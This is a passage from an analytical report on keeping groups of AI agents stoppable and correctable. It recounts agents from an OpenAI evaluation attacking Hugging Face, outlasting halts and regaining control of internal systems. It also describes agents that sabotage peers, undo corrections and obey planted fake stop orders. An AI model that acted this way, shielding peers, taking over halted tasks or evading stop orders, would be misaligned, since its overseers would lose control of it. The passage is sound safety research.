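| Hugging Face shut the agents out | Remaining agents reported that their access no longer worked | This happened on July 13, when activity had already fallen |

The simultaneous halt explains the timing and breadth of the fall better than anything else in the table. Disappointing results probably contributed, and Wijk and colleagues give both reasons for the attack's decline. But poor results alone should have led agents to switch projects rather than quietened the whole board. Some of the remaining agents did switch, and by July 13 they had turned back to OpenAI's own systems.

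But the attack continued after the halt. OpenAI's timeline lists further steps starting about five hours later, and agents copied some of Hugging Face's private source code early on July 13. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, in which the last recovered action was at 14:14 UTC that day, almost 37 hours after the halt. The agents that stopped on July 12 included all eleven main coordinators, but they were therefore not a cut set for the attack.

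By July 13 another agent was coordinating much of the survivors' work. After a case of mistaken identity on the board, it began signing its messages so that others could check who wrote them, and within about three hours at least 18 more agents had published signatures of their own. The earlier coordinators stopped at the same time as many ordinary members, so we can't tell which loss reduced activity more. Finding out would require halting only the coordinators, or only the same number of other agents.

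On July 13, Hugging Face removed access that all the agents needed, so its action worked however many substitutes were left and did not depend on finding every agent. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected and responded to the intrusion. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay objects that most of the attackers had stopped before this defence began. Hugging Face's chief executive replied that it had helped to close routes that the surviving agents were still using. These accounts are consistent if the halt removed most of the agents and the loss of access stopped the rest.

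When the remaining agents lost access, one told the board that its line of work was dead, but another took the failure for a temporary fault and decided to wait until the service recovered. If Hugging Face had restored the old access a few hours later, that second agent might have continued its work.

### After July 13

The investigators' remit ended on July 13, so the account of later events comes mainly from OpenAI. But the investigators did notice that a later set of agents had found the board again and adopted the practice of signing messages, which agents that survived the July 12 halt had begun only on July 13. The later agents signed many more messages than the agents that started the practice.

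OpenAI reports that, between July 13 and 19, agents turned to the company's own research systems and gained extensive control over part of them. On July 19, agents in a separate evaluation, running on a different internal model, found material that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain a level of control that the earlier agents had once held. The work could pass from one group to the other because stopping the earlier runs had not removed what those agents had stored.

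According to OpenAI, the later agents inherited useful material, but OpenAI does not trace it to the experiments in which agents gave up their runs. This account supports a narrower claim than the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, which suggests that the earlier agents' sacrifices allowed the later ones to succeed.

An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to begin stopping the agents then running ExploitGym. By July 20 it had blocked the evaluation from starting again and disabled the parts of the service that held the messages. By July 23 it had shut down all reported work that used the family of internal models involved and locked away the models' weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives.

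Successive stops covered more of the possible substitutes. The first halted agents already at work, the next prevented the evaluation from producing new ones, and the later ones withdrew the models that anyone could have used to start another copy. On July 29, ten days after the first stop, OpenAI found another version from the same model family still in use and shut it down too.

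## When other agents make up for a correction

OpenAI's stops in July 2026 were meant to end an activity. Often a principal instead wants an agent to keep working but do less of one thing or do it differently. Such a correction can fail even if the agent obeys it completely, because other agents may do extra work that offsets the limit (compensation).

Suppose five agents send promotional messages for a shop. Each is told to keep sending as long as another message is worth more than it costs, and each sends 2,000 a day. The manager looks at one agent's log, decides that 2,000 is too many and limits that agent to 1,000. The agent complies. Customers now get fewer messages and give each one more attention, so the other four agents find it worthwhile to send slightly more. All five have followed their instructions, yet customers receive nearly as many messages as before.

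This is harder to notice than a full takeover after a halt. The corrected agent keeps working, and its log shows exactly the change the manager ordered. The extra messages are in the other agents' logs, a few in each.

### How much the others add back

The following model is meant only to show what the size of the effect depends on. It does not come from the literature, and nobody has tested it on AI agents.

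Suppose *n* agents do a total amount of work *X*, which gives them a shared benefit of *aX* − *bX*²/2. An agent that does an amount *x* of that work also takes a loss of *cx*²/2. Here *b* measures how quickly the benefit of further work falls as the total grows, and *c* measures how quickly the loss from further work rises as an agent does more.

One more unit of work is worth *a* − *bX* and costs the agent *cx*, so each agent works until the two are equal. Now the principal cuts one agent's work by one unit, and the others add *A* units between them. The total falls by 1 − *A*, which raises the value of a further unit by *b*(1 − *A*). Each of the *n* − 1 other agents therefore adds *b*(1 − *A*)/*c*. Their additions have to sum to *A*, which gives

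*A* = *b*(*n* − 1) / (*c* + *b*(*n* − 1)).

| Number of agents | Share offset if *b* = 0 | Share offset if *b* = *c*/4 | Share offset if *b* = *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 11 | 0% | 71% | 91% |

For the shop, count messages in thousands and let *a* = 12 and *b* = *c* = 1. Each agent then sends 2,000 messages, and the total is 10,000. When the manager limits one agent to 1,000, the other four send 2,200 each, and the total is 9,800. She has cut that agent's output by 1,000 messages, but customers get only 200 fewer. If she halted the agent, the others would send 2,400 each, and customers would still get 9,600.

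In a larger group, the other agents offset more of the correction, but each adds less. With *b* = *c* and eleven agents, each of the other ten adds only 0.09 of a unit, which a principal could easily mistake for ordinary variation. She is more likely to notice compensation if she tracks the group's total.

Correcting several agents helps little until she has corrected nearly all of them. The next table again has five agents and *b* = *c*, and she cuts each corrected agent's work by one unit.

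| Agents corrected | Work removed | Work the others add | Fall in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Correcting the fifth agent reduces the total by more than correcting the first four did.

Agents compensate in this model only if *b* is above zero, which makes them substitutes. If *b* is zero, the others have no reason to change what they do. If *b* is negative, the agents are complements and the others cut back too. With five agents and *b* = −*c*/10, the others remove another two thirds of a unit, so the total reduction is larger than the principal ordered.

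Some real tasks seem to have a *b* close to zero. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and shared a forum. They kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate, so further searching had not yet lost much of its value. If a principal told one of these agents to search less, under the model the others would have no reason to search more.

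A single number for total work also leaves out tasks in which one agent's work cannot replace another's. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes systems whose reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts from those whose reliability depends on the smallest effort. In the second kind, extra work by the other agents cannot make up for a limit on the agent that does the least.

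The formula gives the level at which a group would settle, but the group may not settle. Suppose all four unrestricted agents in the shop notice the missing 1,000 messages at once, and each expects the other three to carry on as before. Each then adds 500, and customers get 11,000 messages, more than before the correction. If the agents keep reacting this way, the total swings up and down by larger and larger amounts.

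Agents built on the same model may be prone to this because they tend to react alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work together gave a branch of their code the same name. In another, agents shared a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on how to proceed, though it says this would depend on their instructions and on how cooperative the model is.

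### What economists know about offsetting gifts

Economists found a stronger version of this effect in private gifts to public goods, such as a park that everyone benefits from, whoever pays. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, proved that moving income from one giver to another does not change the total they give. Suppose two neighbours each give 30 to a park, and 10 of income then moves from the first to the second. The first now gives 20 and the second gives 40, so the park still gets 60 and each neighbour has as much left for private spending as before. This is true even if one of them cares much more about the park.

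The result holds only if everyone whose income changes is already a giver, nobody loses more than they were giving, and there is only one such public good. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's *On the private provision of public goods* (1986) confirmed that small transfers among givers leave the total unchanged, and found that larger ones alter it by changing who gives. The exact offset follows from each giver choosing rationally in response to the others, as Faias, Moreno-García and Myles explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (2020). It does not depend on special assumptions about preferences.

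For AI agents, the closest parallel is a correction that moves resources. Suppose each of two agents divides ten hours of computing time between a shared report and a project of its own. The principal thinks agent 1 has too much influence on the report, so she moves two of agent 1's hours to agent 2. If the agents choose as Warr's givers do, agent 1 spends two fewer hours on the report and agent 2 spends two more. The report and each agent's own project get as much time as before. The principal has succeeded if she wanted agent 1 to do less of the report, but not if she wanted less total work on it.

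Simply limiting one agent's work gives the others no extra resources, so they make up for only part of the cut. This follows from the equation that Faias and colleagues use for a giver's choice. If each giver would put half of any extra income into the public good, the others replace 50% of a cut in a group of two and 80% in a group of five. The model above gives the same figures when *b* = *c*.

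Agents may also offset an order to do more of something. If a principal orders them to do more error checking, for example, they may cut back on the checks they were already doing by choice. Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tested the equivalent with students. In groups of three, each student decided how many of seven tokens to put into a shared fund, and Andreoni set the payoffs so that each would give three in equilibrium. For some groups, the first two tokens were compulsory, like a tax. In theory this should not change the total, because each student can give one more token by choice and still reach three.

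In fact, the taxed students contributed 0.57 tokens more on average than the untaxed ones, so they offset 71.5% of the two compulsory tokens. In the last round of each game, they offset 84%. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann repeated the experiment in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis* and found almost complete offsetting. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* tested Warr's theorem itself by moving income between members of a group. The group's total contribution stayed about the same, although individuals adjusted less than the theory predicts.

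People can undo most of a policy even when they cannot talk to one another and don't intend to defeat it. Nobody knows how closely AI agents would follow the same pattern. The theory assumes that each giver knows the others' circumstances. Barbieri and Malueg show that when givers don't know one another's incomes, the offset can be smaller than, equal to or larger than the forced change.

Andreoni takes the incomplete offset as evidence that people get some private satisfaction from giving, so someone else's gift doesn't fully replace their own. An agent's reward could have a similar effect. An agent trained with rewards only for its own actions has less reason to fill a gap left by others than one that shares a reward for the group's result.

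### Wanted, unforeseen and deliberate compensation

When an agent is faulty, the principal usually wants the others to make up for it. In *MeshHeal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a network of language-model agents to handle faults in which an agent still responds normally but its work gets worse. Neighbouring agents with the right skills score each piece of work from 0 to 1. If the score is 0.40 or less, two reviewers discuss the work, and if they still rate it that low, they correct it before it is used. An agent whose scores stay low gets no more ordinary tasks until it does well on trial ones. While some agents were faulty, the network answered 83.9% of questions correctly, compared with 80.7% for the best alternative.

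Chen and colleagues simulated faults by switching an agent to a weaker model. The other agents recognise a fault only by the quality of the work, so they might mistake a correction for a fault. For example, a principal might tell one agent to leave out any claim it can't confirm. If its neighbours don't know about this instruction, they may rate its shorter answers lower, put the missing claims back and eventually send the work to another agent. The network would be working as designed, and the principal would not have foreseen the result.

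The agents' logs, and even their reasoning, may look the same whether the principal wanted other agents to make up for a correction or didn't foresee that they would. Only her purpose distinguishes the two cases, so an investigator has to look at what she ordered and why.

Deliberate compensation is different because the agents know what the correction is for and add work to defeat it. The best evidence that compensation is deliberate is how the agents behave when the principal tells them more.

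| What the other agents know | If compensation is unforeseen | If it is deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Less work is getting done | They add work | They add work |
| The principal has limited one agent | They may still add work | They add work |
| The principal wants less work in total | They stop adding work | They continue, perhaps less openly |

Agents might also continue in the last row because they still have their original instructions and don't know whether those or the new ones take priority. Unclear priorities explained much of the resistance in the shutdown tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before treating further compensation as deliberate, the principal should therefore state that the lower total overrides earlier instructions.

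The amount of extra work is weaker evidence. In the shop, agents that weigh costs against benefits send 2,200 messages each, which leaves the total slightly below the original 10,000. If they each sent 2,250, the total would return to exactly 10,000, which would suggest they were aiming for that figure. They might be doing so to defeat the limit, or to meet a daily quota that nobody has changed.

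Messages in which agents plan to get around a correction, like the plans on the message board of July 2026, would be more direct evidence that the compensation is deliberate. Even without such messages, it could be deliberate, because similar agents may arrive at the same response without communicating.

### Agents that reverse one another's changes

A correction can also change how an agent works, and other agents may then undo that agent's work. If a principal tells one agent to rewrite a program in a new language while its teammates still have orders to use the old one, she has given the group incompatible instructions.

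Anthropic created this kind of conflict deliberately. It gave three copies of the same Claude model the job of converting one program, but told each to use a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 runs per model, each lasting four hours.

With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, protected their own, stopped one another's programs and revoked one another's access. In one sense all three agents were obedient, since each was trying to finish its assigned job.

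How the conflicts ended depended on the model. Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended when one agent locked the others out, or did not end at all. In other runs, all but one of the agents gave up. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, often after the agents recognised that the others simply had different instructions. Some agents apologised, undid what they had done to the others' work and asked for a human to step in. But the more capable models were not always gentler, as agents running on the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace.

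Agents can reach a truce without doing what the principal wants. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to compare the speed of their versions and let the winner keep the program. One agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. If one of the losers had been acting on a principal's correction, the group would have cancelled that correction peacefully, and the corrected agent would have consented.

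This study is only indirect evidence about corrections. No principal changed any agent's instructions during a run, and the agents could not tell whose instructions should come first. Only one of the three jobs could succeed, so the agents had a much stronger reason to reverse one another's work than agents with a common aim would have. The study shows that agents following incompatible orders may repeatedly undo one another's changes, but it does not show how often teammates would undo a correction.

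Anthropic's other experiments suggest that this depends partly on the model. When groups of agents spent 12 hours building a computer game together, agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly kept to their own files, while Sonnet 5 agents worked on one another's files much more. A correction to how one agent writes its part is probably safer in the first kind of group, because other agents rarely touch that part.

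A smaller experiment did include an agent with the authority to correct others. The blog post *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* describes a team of six agents, running on a small OpenAI model, that studied random networks. In six of eleven runs, one agent had secret instructions to distort the results in the name of scientific standards, even if the team's coordinator objected. In one of these runs, the coordinator wrote a program that automatically reversed this agent's changes, and the agent wrote one that changed the others' results back. In another, teammates repeatedly removed the agent's changes, but it restored them each time, and its version was the final one.

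Here the corrected agent, more than the others, undid the correction, so this is more resistance than compensation. In another run, the agent refused to fix its part and the team handed in the study without it. The other agents could have redone the missing part but chose not to, so compensation isn't automatic even when a gap is obvious. Eleven runs with one model are too few to show how common these outcomes are.

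An agent may also undo another's work by accident. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* quotes a coding agent that acknowledged a warning about conflicting changes and then overwrote its partner's code. The researchers blame such failures on agents confusing where an edit should go with what the edit should be. A reversed change therefore does not by itself show that an agent objected to it.

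### A direct test

No experiment appears to have measured how much agents make up for a principal's correction of one of them. The closest is *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026), which put seven language models in a group chat to plan a fictional project, along with an eighth that produced only error messages. In 21 runs of the basic version, the other models responded to the failure 13 times, in six of the runs. Eight responses only remarked on the absence. In two, one model took over the missing member's work, and in three the group divided it up. The eighth model had broken down and had not been corrected by a principal, and El Kandoussi studied the models' messages but not the quality of their plans.

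*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) measured how much a group's performance fell when mistakes were inserted into the work of some agents. It fell by 5.5% in teams with a hierarchy and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other arrangements, so the structure of a group seems to affect how much faulty agents harm its performance. But a small fall can mean either that the other agents compensated or that the faulty agent had contributed little, so a test of compensation also has to record how much work each of the other agents does.

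The shop could serve as such a test if simulated customers gave less attention to each message as the total grew. Each day, five agents would see the previous day's total and decide how many messages to send. Once their output was steady, the researchers would limit one agent to half its usual number and measure what share of the removed messages the other four replaced. With payoffs chosen so that *b* = *c*, as in Andreoni's tables for students, the model predicts 80%. It predicts 50% for a group of two and 91% for a group of eleven.

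The researchers would then vary what the other four agents know. In the first version, the agents would learn only the total. In the second, they would hear that the fifth agent was faulty, and in the third, that the manager had limited it. In the fourth, they would hear that the manager wanted customers to receive fewer messages and that this took priority over their earlier instructions. In a control version, customers would respond to each message the same way no matter how many they received. If the agents still compensated in the control, they would need a motive other than the value of the extra messages.

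If agents offset most of the limit in the first version and almost none of it in the fourth, a principal could prevent most compensation by telling the whole group what the correction is for. If they offset about as much in both versions, explaining the correction would not be enough.

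## Designing agents and stop orders that cover substitutes

If explaining a correction isn't enough, the principal can change the agents' goals or change what her orders cover. Researchers have proposed several designs for an agent that accepts its own shutdown. In a group, agents should also refrain from arranging a substitute to get around a stop order, taking over a task that the principal wanted to end, and shielding a peer from shutdown. Most of these designs concern a single agent, and the rest extend only to agents that it creates, so they don't specify how an agent should treat an independent peer.

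### Indifference to one's own button

Utility indifference, the balancing technique that Soares and colleagues analyse, makes an agent choose as though nobody will ever press its shutdown button. This is useful in a group because the agent gains nothing from briefing a successor in case it is halted, so it won't use resources to do so. It may still hand work to a peer because that is quicker.

This agent treats a peer's button like any other event. Suppose two agents are writing a report worth 10, or only 6 if the principal halts one of them. She will halt the peer with probability one half, and the other agent can block this by giving up 1. It expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 if it leaves the peer's button alone and 10 − 1 = 9 if it blocks it. So it blocks the peer's stop, although it would give up nothing to block its own.

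A designer could have the agent count a press of either its own button or the peer's as a press. The agent would then assume that neither button will be pressed, expect 10 from doing nothing and 9 from blocking, and leave the peer's button alone. To keep the agent from taking over the peer's task as well, the designer would have to give it another utility function to follow once the principal has halted the peer. That function would have to rate the peer's task higher unfinished than finished.

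This extension is only a suggestion, and it would inherit the known faults of the original. An indifferent agent won't give up anything to keep its successors stoppable, and it likewise wouldn't repair a peer's broken stop mechanism if that meant giving anything up. The agent that presses its own button when a coin lands tails could press a peer's button instead and keep running itself.

A penalty for shielding peers may not prevent it, though it looks simpler. Soares and colleagues argue against penalties of this kind because an agent that still has a reason to resist will look for methods that the penalty's definition leaves out. They compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. A penalty for shielding would need an especially wide definition, since an agent can protect a peer just by giving it a good grade.

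### No preference about how long to run

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes agents with "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. The agent may prefer one two-day life to another, but it has no preference between a one-day life and a two-day life, however much better one is. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

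Thornley proves that, under some further conditions on rational choice, such an agent judges an action by adding up how well it would do for each possible length, without weighting the results by how likely each length is. Resisting shutdown nearly always takes some time or computing power, which lowers the result for every length, so the agent doesn't resist.

Suppose an agent produces 10 units a day with a peer's help and 6 alone, and may run for one or two days. Resisting its own stop lowers its first-day output by 1 unit, and so does blocking the peer's stop. In the last two rows of the table, the principal plans to halt the peer after the first day.

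| The agent's choice | Output if it runs for one day | Output if it runs for two days | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept its own stop | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Resist its own stop | 9 | 19 | 28 |
| Let the principal halt the peer | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| Block the peer's stop | 9 | 19 | 28 |

The POST agent accepts its own stop. An ordinary agent would resist if resisting raised its chance of a second day from 10% to 90%, because its expected output would rise from 11 to 18. But the POST agent blocks the peer's stop. Losing the peer would make its two-day life worse without making it shorter, so its neutrality about length doesn't apply.

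An agent might also create new agents that resist shutdown. Thornley answers that the easiest way for an agent to make a new one is to copy itself, and the copy would be just as neutral about how long it runs. Making a capable agent without this neutrality would probably require a training process, which people could watch for. This helps with new agents, but each copy is neutral only about how long it runs itself, so two copies could each accept being stopped and still protect the other from being stopped.

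Takeover is no easier to rule out. Whatever the length of the agent's life, that life goes better by the agent's own preferences if it finishes what a halted peer left undone. Thornley discusses a related accident, in which an agent that wants paperclips builds its factory on top of its shutdown button because the site is convenient. He proposes having several ways to shut the agent down. That wouldn't prevent a takeover, which happens after the halted agent's button has worked. Whether an agent briefs a successor depends on whether it values what happens after its own shutdown. If it does, having a successor makes a life of any length better by its own preferences.

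One could widen the rule so that an agent has no preference between histories in which any member of the group runs for a different length of time. In the example, the agent would compare outputs with the peer's running time held fixed. Over two days, blocking would lower output from 16 to 15 if the principal halted the peer, and from 20 to 19 if she didn't, so the agent would not block the peer's stop. It could still take over the peer's work afterwards. It would also not give up any output to keep a peer from crashing, so the group would lose some fault tolerance.

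The single-agent rule already lowers performance. Thorstad describes a simulated game that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary learner presses it because the longer game leaves time to collect both coins. A neutral agent chooses between the two lengths at random, and would still do so if the longer game offered a thousand coins. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in small grid games and found near-optimal scores for neutrality and usefulness. But their measure of usefulness compares each game only with the best possible game of the same length, so it doesn't count the coins an agent misses when it chooses the shorter game. Neutrality about one's own running time has been proved in a model and tested in simple agents, but the version for groups has not been proved or tested.

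### Agents that want to be stopped

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that developers might be able to train such agents with reinforcement learning, and that the agents would avoid some of the dangerous sub-goals that other goals encourage. The agents would also act as trip wires, because an agent that gained the power to shut itself down would do so, revealing the new ability.

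It is hard to get work out of agents that seek shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that loses reward at every step until it reaches shutdown. It is fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of doing its tasks. A principal could avoid this by controlling the shutdown switch and halting the agent only once its task is done.

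In a group, that bargain can bring the old problems back. Suppose she promises to halt two agents when they finish a shared report, which would take them three days together or one of them six days alone. If she halts one at the start, the other waits three more days for its own shutdown. It therefore has a reason to protect its peer, to take over the peer's work if protection fails, and to pass work to any faster agent. She would do better to promise each agent a shutdown for finishing its own part, although neither would then have a reason to cover for the other if it breaks down.

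Automatic replacement would also make an agent's shutdown less reliable as a warning. If a controller starts a new copy whenever an agent halts, people may mistake the shutdown for an ordinary restart.

A shutdown-seeking agent might manipulate people into halting it, for instance by misbehaving. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their design can overcome this problem. A stop order that covers the whole group would make the problem harder, because one agent could get the whole group shut down by misbehaving.

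### Objectives in strict order

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate objectives, in order of priority:

1. Wait for the human's decision.
2. Keep its own off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid side effects, especially ones that cannot be undone.
5. Do the task.

Each objective has a weight, and the weights are far enough apart that the task can never outweigh the safety objectives. Suppose the task scores between −1 and 1, the smallest side effect that should count scores −0.1, and the weights are 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1. That side effect lowers the total by 0.1 × 21 = 2.1, while the task can change it by at most 2, so the agent avoids the side effect. Waiting scores +1 and acting at once scores −1, a difference of 2 × 34 = 68 after weighting. By acting at once, the agent could gain at most 44 + 21 + 2 = 67 from truthfulness, side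 effects and the task together, so it waits.

For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy under these objectives always waits. Another theorem covers agents that act over many steps and can start other agents. It puts an upper limit on the chance that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. This guarantee has several conditions:

- Every agent it starts has the same objectives.
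- Errors in the learned objectives and in planning are small compared with the gaps between priorities.
- The gaps are also large compared with everything the agent might gain at later steps.

To guarantee that the human also benefits, Nayebi assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever she expects its action to do harm, and that shutting down at once would not itself be harmful.

The theorem's condition about later steps limits it to very short-sighted agents, so it doesn't cover agents that plan a project over days. Let γ again be the weight that the agent gives to the next step's reward. The theorem requires the safety margin for side effects to be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the combined weight of all five objectives. That margin is always smaller than the side-effect objective's own weight, α₄, and the combined weight is more than 4α₄ because three of the other weights are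 larger than α₄. So γ/(1 − γ) has to be below 1/8, and γ below 1/9. A reward two steps away then counts for less than 1.3% of an immediate one.

The ranking does help with one problem in groups. In the off-switch game with rival drafts, an agent whose peer acted gained 0.10 by acting instead of waiting. Nayebi's agents value waiting for its own sake, whatever a peer does, so a gain this small would not lead them to act. If every agent has these objectives, and the values at stake are bounded as Nayebi requires, they all wait. An agent without these objectives could still act, and the human would lose control of its action.

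None of the five objectives directly forbids an agent from taking over a halted peer's task or shielding the peer. The second objective protects only the agent's own switch, and the condition on inheritance covers only agents that the agent itself starts, not peers that somebody else started. The human can block either action because each step needs her approval, including writing a note for a successor. But she has to notice what the step is for, and if five agents each take 200 steps a day, she gets 1,000 requests.

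A designer could make the fourth objective cover more behaviors by choosing what it measures. The objective compares measures of the agent's surroundings with what they would have been if the agent had done nothing at that step. Measuring whether the peer's switch still works would discourage shielding. Measuring whether a halted task stays halted would discourage takeovers, including those the designer wants after a breakdown.

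She also can't expect to certify every agent that might join the group. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent that an attacker might have altered, whether it will ever break these rules, though it is feasible to check for violations within a limited number of steps. The proofs concern idealised agents, and Nayebi does not present the framework as ready-made for current language models.

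### Attaching the stop to the task

A principal often can't redesign the agents because another company trained them. She can still choose what to order and which agents the order covers.

| Proposal | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attach the stop to the task | Only suggested | Halts harmless work if the records are poor |
| State the reason for the stop | Tested on single agents, but not for takeover | Does damage if the reason is wrong |
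| Sign the order | Tested on single agents | Every agent needs a way to check it |
| Halt a cut set at once | Follows from a simple model | Can interrupt services that people need |
| Withdraw a shared resource | Seen in one incident | Harmless users lose it too |
| Divide the work so that values add | Proved in a model | Nobody covers for a broken agent |
| Hide which model a peer is | Only suggested | Agents know less about one another |

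Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a pattern called coordinated shutdown. While the agents work, the system records what each one starts, schedules or hands to others, and which permissions that work uses. When somebody orders a stop, a controller uses these records to cancel running and waiting tasks, remove schedules, withdraw the permissions and disable saved instructions that could restart the work. A separate verifier then checks for anything still running or able to resume. The agents cannot change the records or the controls.

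The order of these steps can matter. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent. Halting the agent would start the task, so the controller has to disable the task first. But if the danger is immediate, verification should come after the stop instead of delaying it.

Records of delegation would not cover an agent that takes over a task without being asked, and they would have missed many of the handovers on the improvised message board of July 2026. A principal therefore needs to attach the stop order to the task itself and send it to every agent that could pick the task up, including agents with no connection to it yet.

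She can attach a correction to the task in the same way. In the shop with five agents, she could limit all promotional messages to 9,000 a day instead of limiting one agent to 1,000. If the system that sends the messages enforces the limit, the other agents can't make up the difference. But the agents may rush to use the shared allowance before it runs out.

### One agent and five substitutes

Suppose one agent is working on a task that any of five others could finish alone. A halt order stops each agent with probability 0.95, independently of the others. If the first agent halts, each substitute that is free to take over does so with probability 0.5.

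With an agent-level stop, the task ends only if the first agent halts and none of the five substitutes takes over. The chance of this is 0.95 × 0.5⁵, or about 3%. With a task-level stop, each substitute takes over only if the order fails to stop it and it would otherwise have taken over, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The chance that the task ends is then 0.95 × 0.975⁵, or about 84%.

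A task-level stop also requires each substitute to recognise the forbidden task, but a substitute might see only a request to "tidy up some figures". To compare the drawbacks, suppose each substitute also does 10 units of harmless work a day.

| Stop | Chance that the task ends | Harmless work lost in a day |
|---|---|---|
| First agent only | 3% | 0 |
| Task, always recognised | 84% | 0 |
| Task, recognised four times in five | 50% | 0 |
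| All six agents | 84% | 47.5 |

Halting the whole group is worth the lost work only if the agents often fail to recognise the task and letting the task continue would do more harm than losing a day's output. A task-level stop would also lose some harmless work if the records wrongly linked other work to the task.

The wider stop also gives the agents more reason to resist. In the earlier formula, the finished task is worth 100, resisting subtracts 10 from that value, and resistance works half the time. With these figures, the first agent's gain from resisting rises from −8 under the agent-level stop to 34 under the task-level one. If only that agent resists, the chance of ending the task falls from 84% to 42%. If the substitutes also want the task done and all six resist, the chance falls to 10%. That is still better than 3%, but only if resistance does no other damage. A principal should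 therefore test how a group responds to a task-level stop before relying on one.

### Giving a reason

By giving the reason for a stop, the order could also tell substitutes whether the principal wants them to take over.

| Reason for the stop | What a substitute may do |
|---|---|
| The agent broke down | Continue the task |
| The agent was doing the task wrongly | Continue under the corrected instructions |
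| Somebody may have tampered with the agent | Start again without using its notes |
| Nobody wants the task any more | Leave the task alone |

Biyani and colleagues provide some evidence that giving a reason for a stop order affects how single agents respond. They used six stop messages, and models failed to comply least often when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. In sessions recorded from real developers, models failed to comply 0.3% of the time with this message and 2.7% of the time with a bare order to stop. One would expect this of an agent whose main goal is to complete useful work, since finishing a cancelled task is no longer useful.

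Giving a reason for a stop order can also backfire. In runs where models could not check who sent the order, they ignored a warning that their budget was nearly spent in 20.6% of cases on one set of programming tasks and 31.1% on another. An order from a human overseer failed in 0.9% and 3.1% of cases, respectively. In one run, Kimi K3 took the budget warning as a reason to finish quickly. People might still want the work done after such a warning, so an agent in a group might also respond by handing its task to a peer with more budget. These tests don't show whether a stated reason would keep another agent from taking over the task, because the messages differed in more than their reasons and no other agent was available to take over.

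The principal also needs a default for whether another agent may take over when one halts without giving a reason. Suppose that 95 of every 100 such halts are breakdowns and the other five are meant to end the task. Forbidding takeover by default delays 95 wanted tasks until she permits it, while allowing it lets five unwanted tasks continue. Forbidding it is better only if continuing an unwanted task does more than 19 times as much harm as delaying a wanted one. That seems unlikely for routine office work, but it may well be true for tasks that could damage other people's systems.

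Agents should not be able to choose the reason given when a peer stops. Otherwise, an agent could keep a cancelled task going by falsely reporting that its peer had crashed.

### Who may stop the group

The more agents an order can halt, the more an impostor can gain by faking it. In another test, Biyani and colleagues hid fake orders to stop in files and query results that models read during a task. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of the 32 fake orders and Grok 4.6 obeyed 15, while Qwen 3.8 27B obeyed none. But Qwen ignored almost half of the genuine orders on similar tasks when it had no way to check them. A group stop is therefore not safe just because the models are willing to obey it.

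Biyani and colleagues then let models check a digital signature, which shows whether an order comes from the trusted operator. On the harder programming tasks, Qwen failed to comply with 11.7% of genuine orders with this check and 47.5% without it. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the rates were 0% and 23%. DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly worse with the check, at 8.5% compared with 6.7% without it.

Agents should pass on the signed order itself so that each can check it. If they accepted a peer's assurance instead, an impostor would need to fool only one of them. With six agents and a 5% chance of fooling each, the impostor would fool at least one 26% of the time. In the July 2026 incident, an agent resumed its part in the attack based only on a peer's word.

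Signing a stop order does not ensure that an agent will obey it. In the recorded developers' sessions, 61% of noncompliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine.

### Halting everything at once, or removing what everyone needs

Halting a whole cut set at once leaves no agent that can finish the task or bring in replacements, but to do this, the principal has to know which agents are currently in the set.

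She can make this easier by letting only a few agents do one essential step, such as publishing the final result. If each of these agents is down 5% of the time and each halt order has a 95% chance of working, all independently, she faces the following choice.

| Agents able to do the step | Time when the step is unavailable by accident | Chance of halting all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
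| 2 | 0.25% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 86% |

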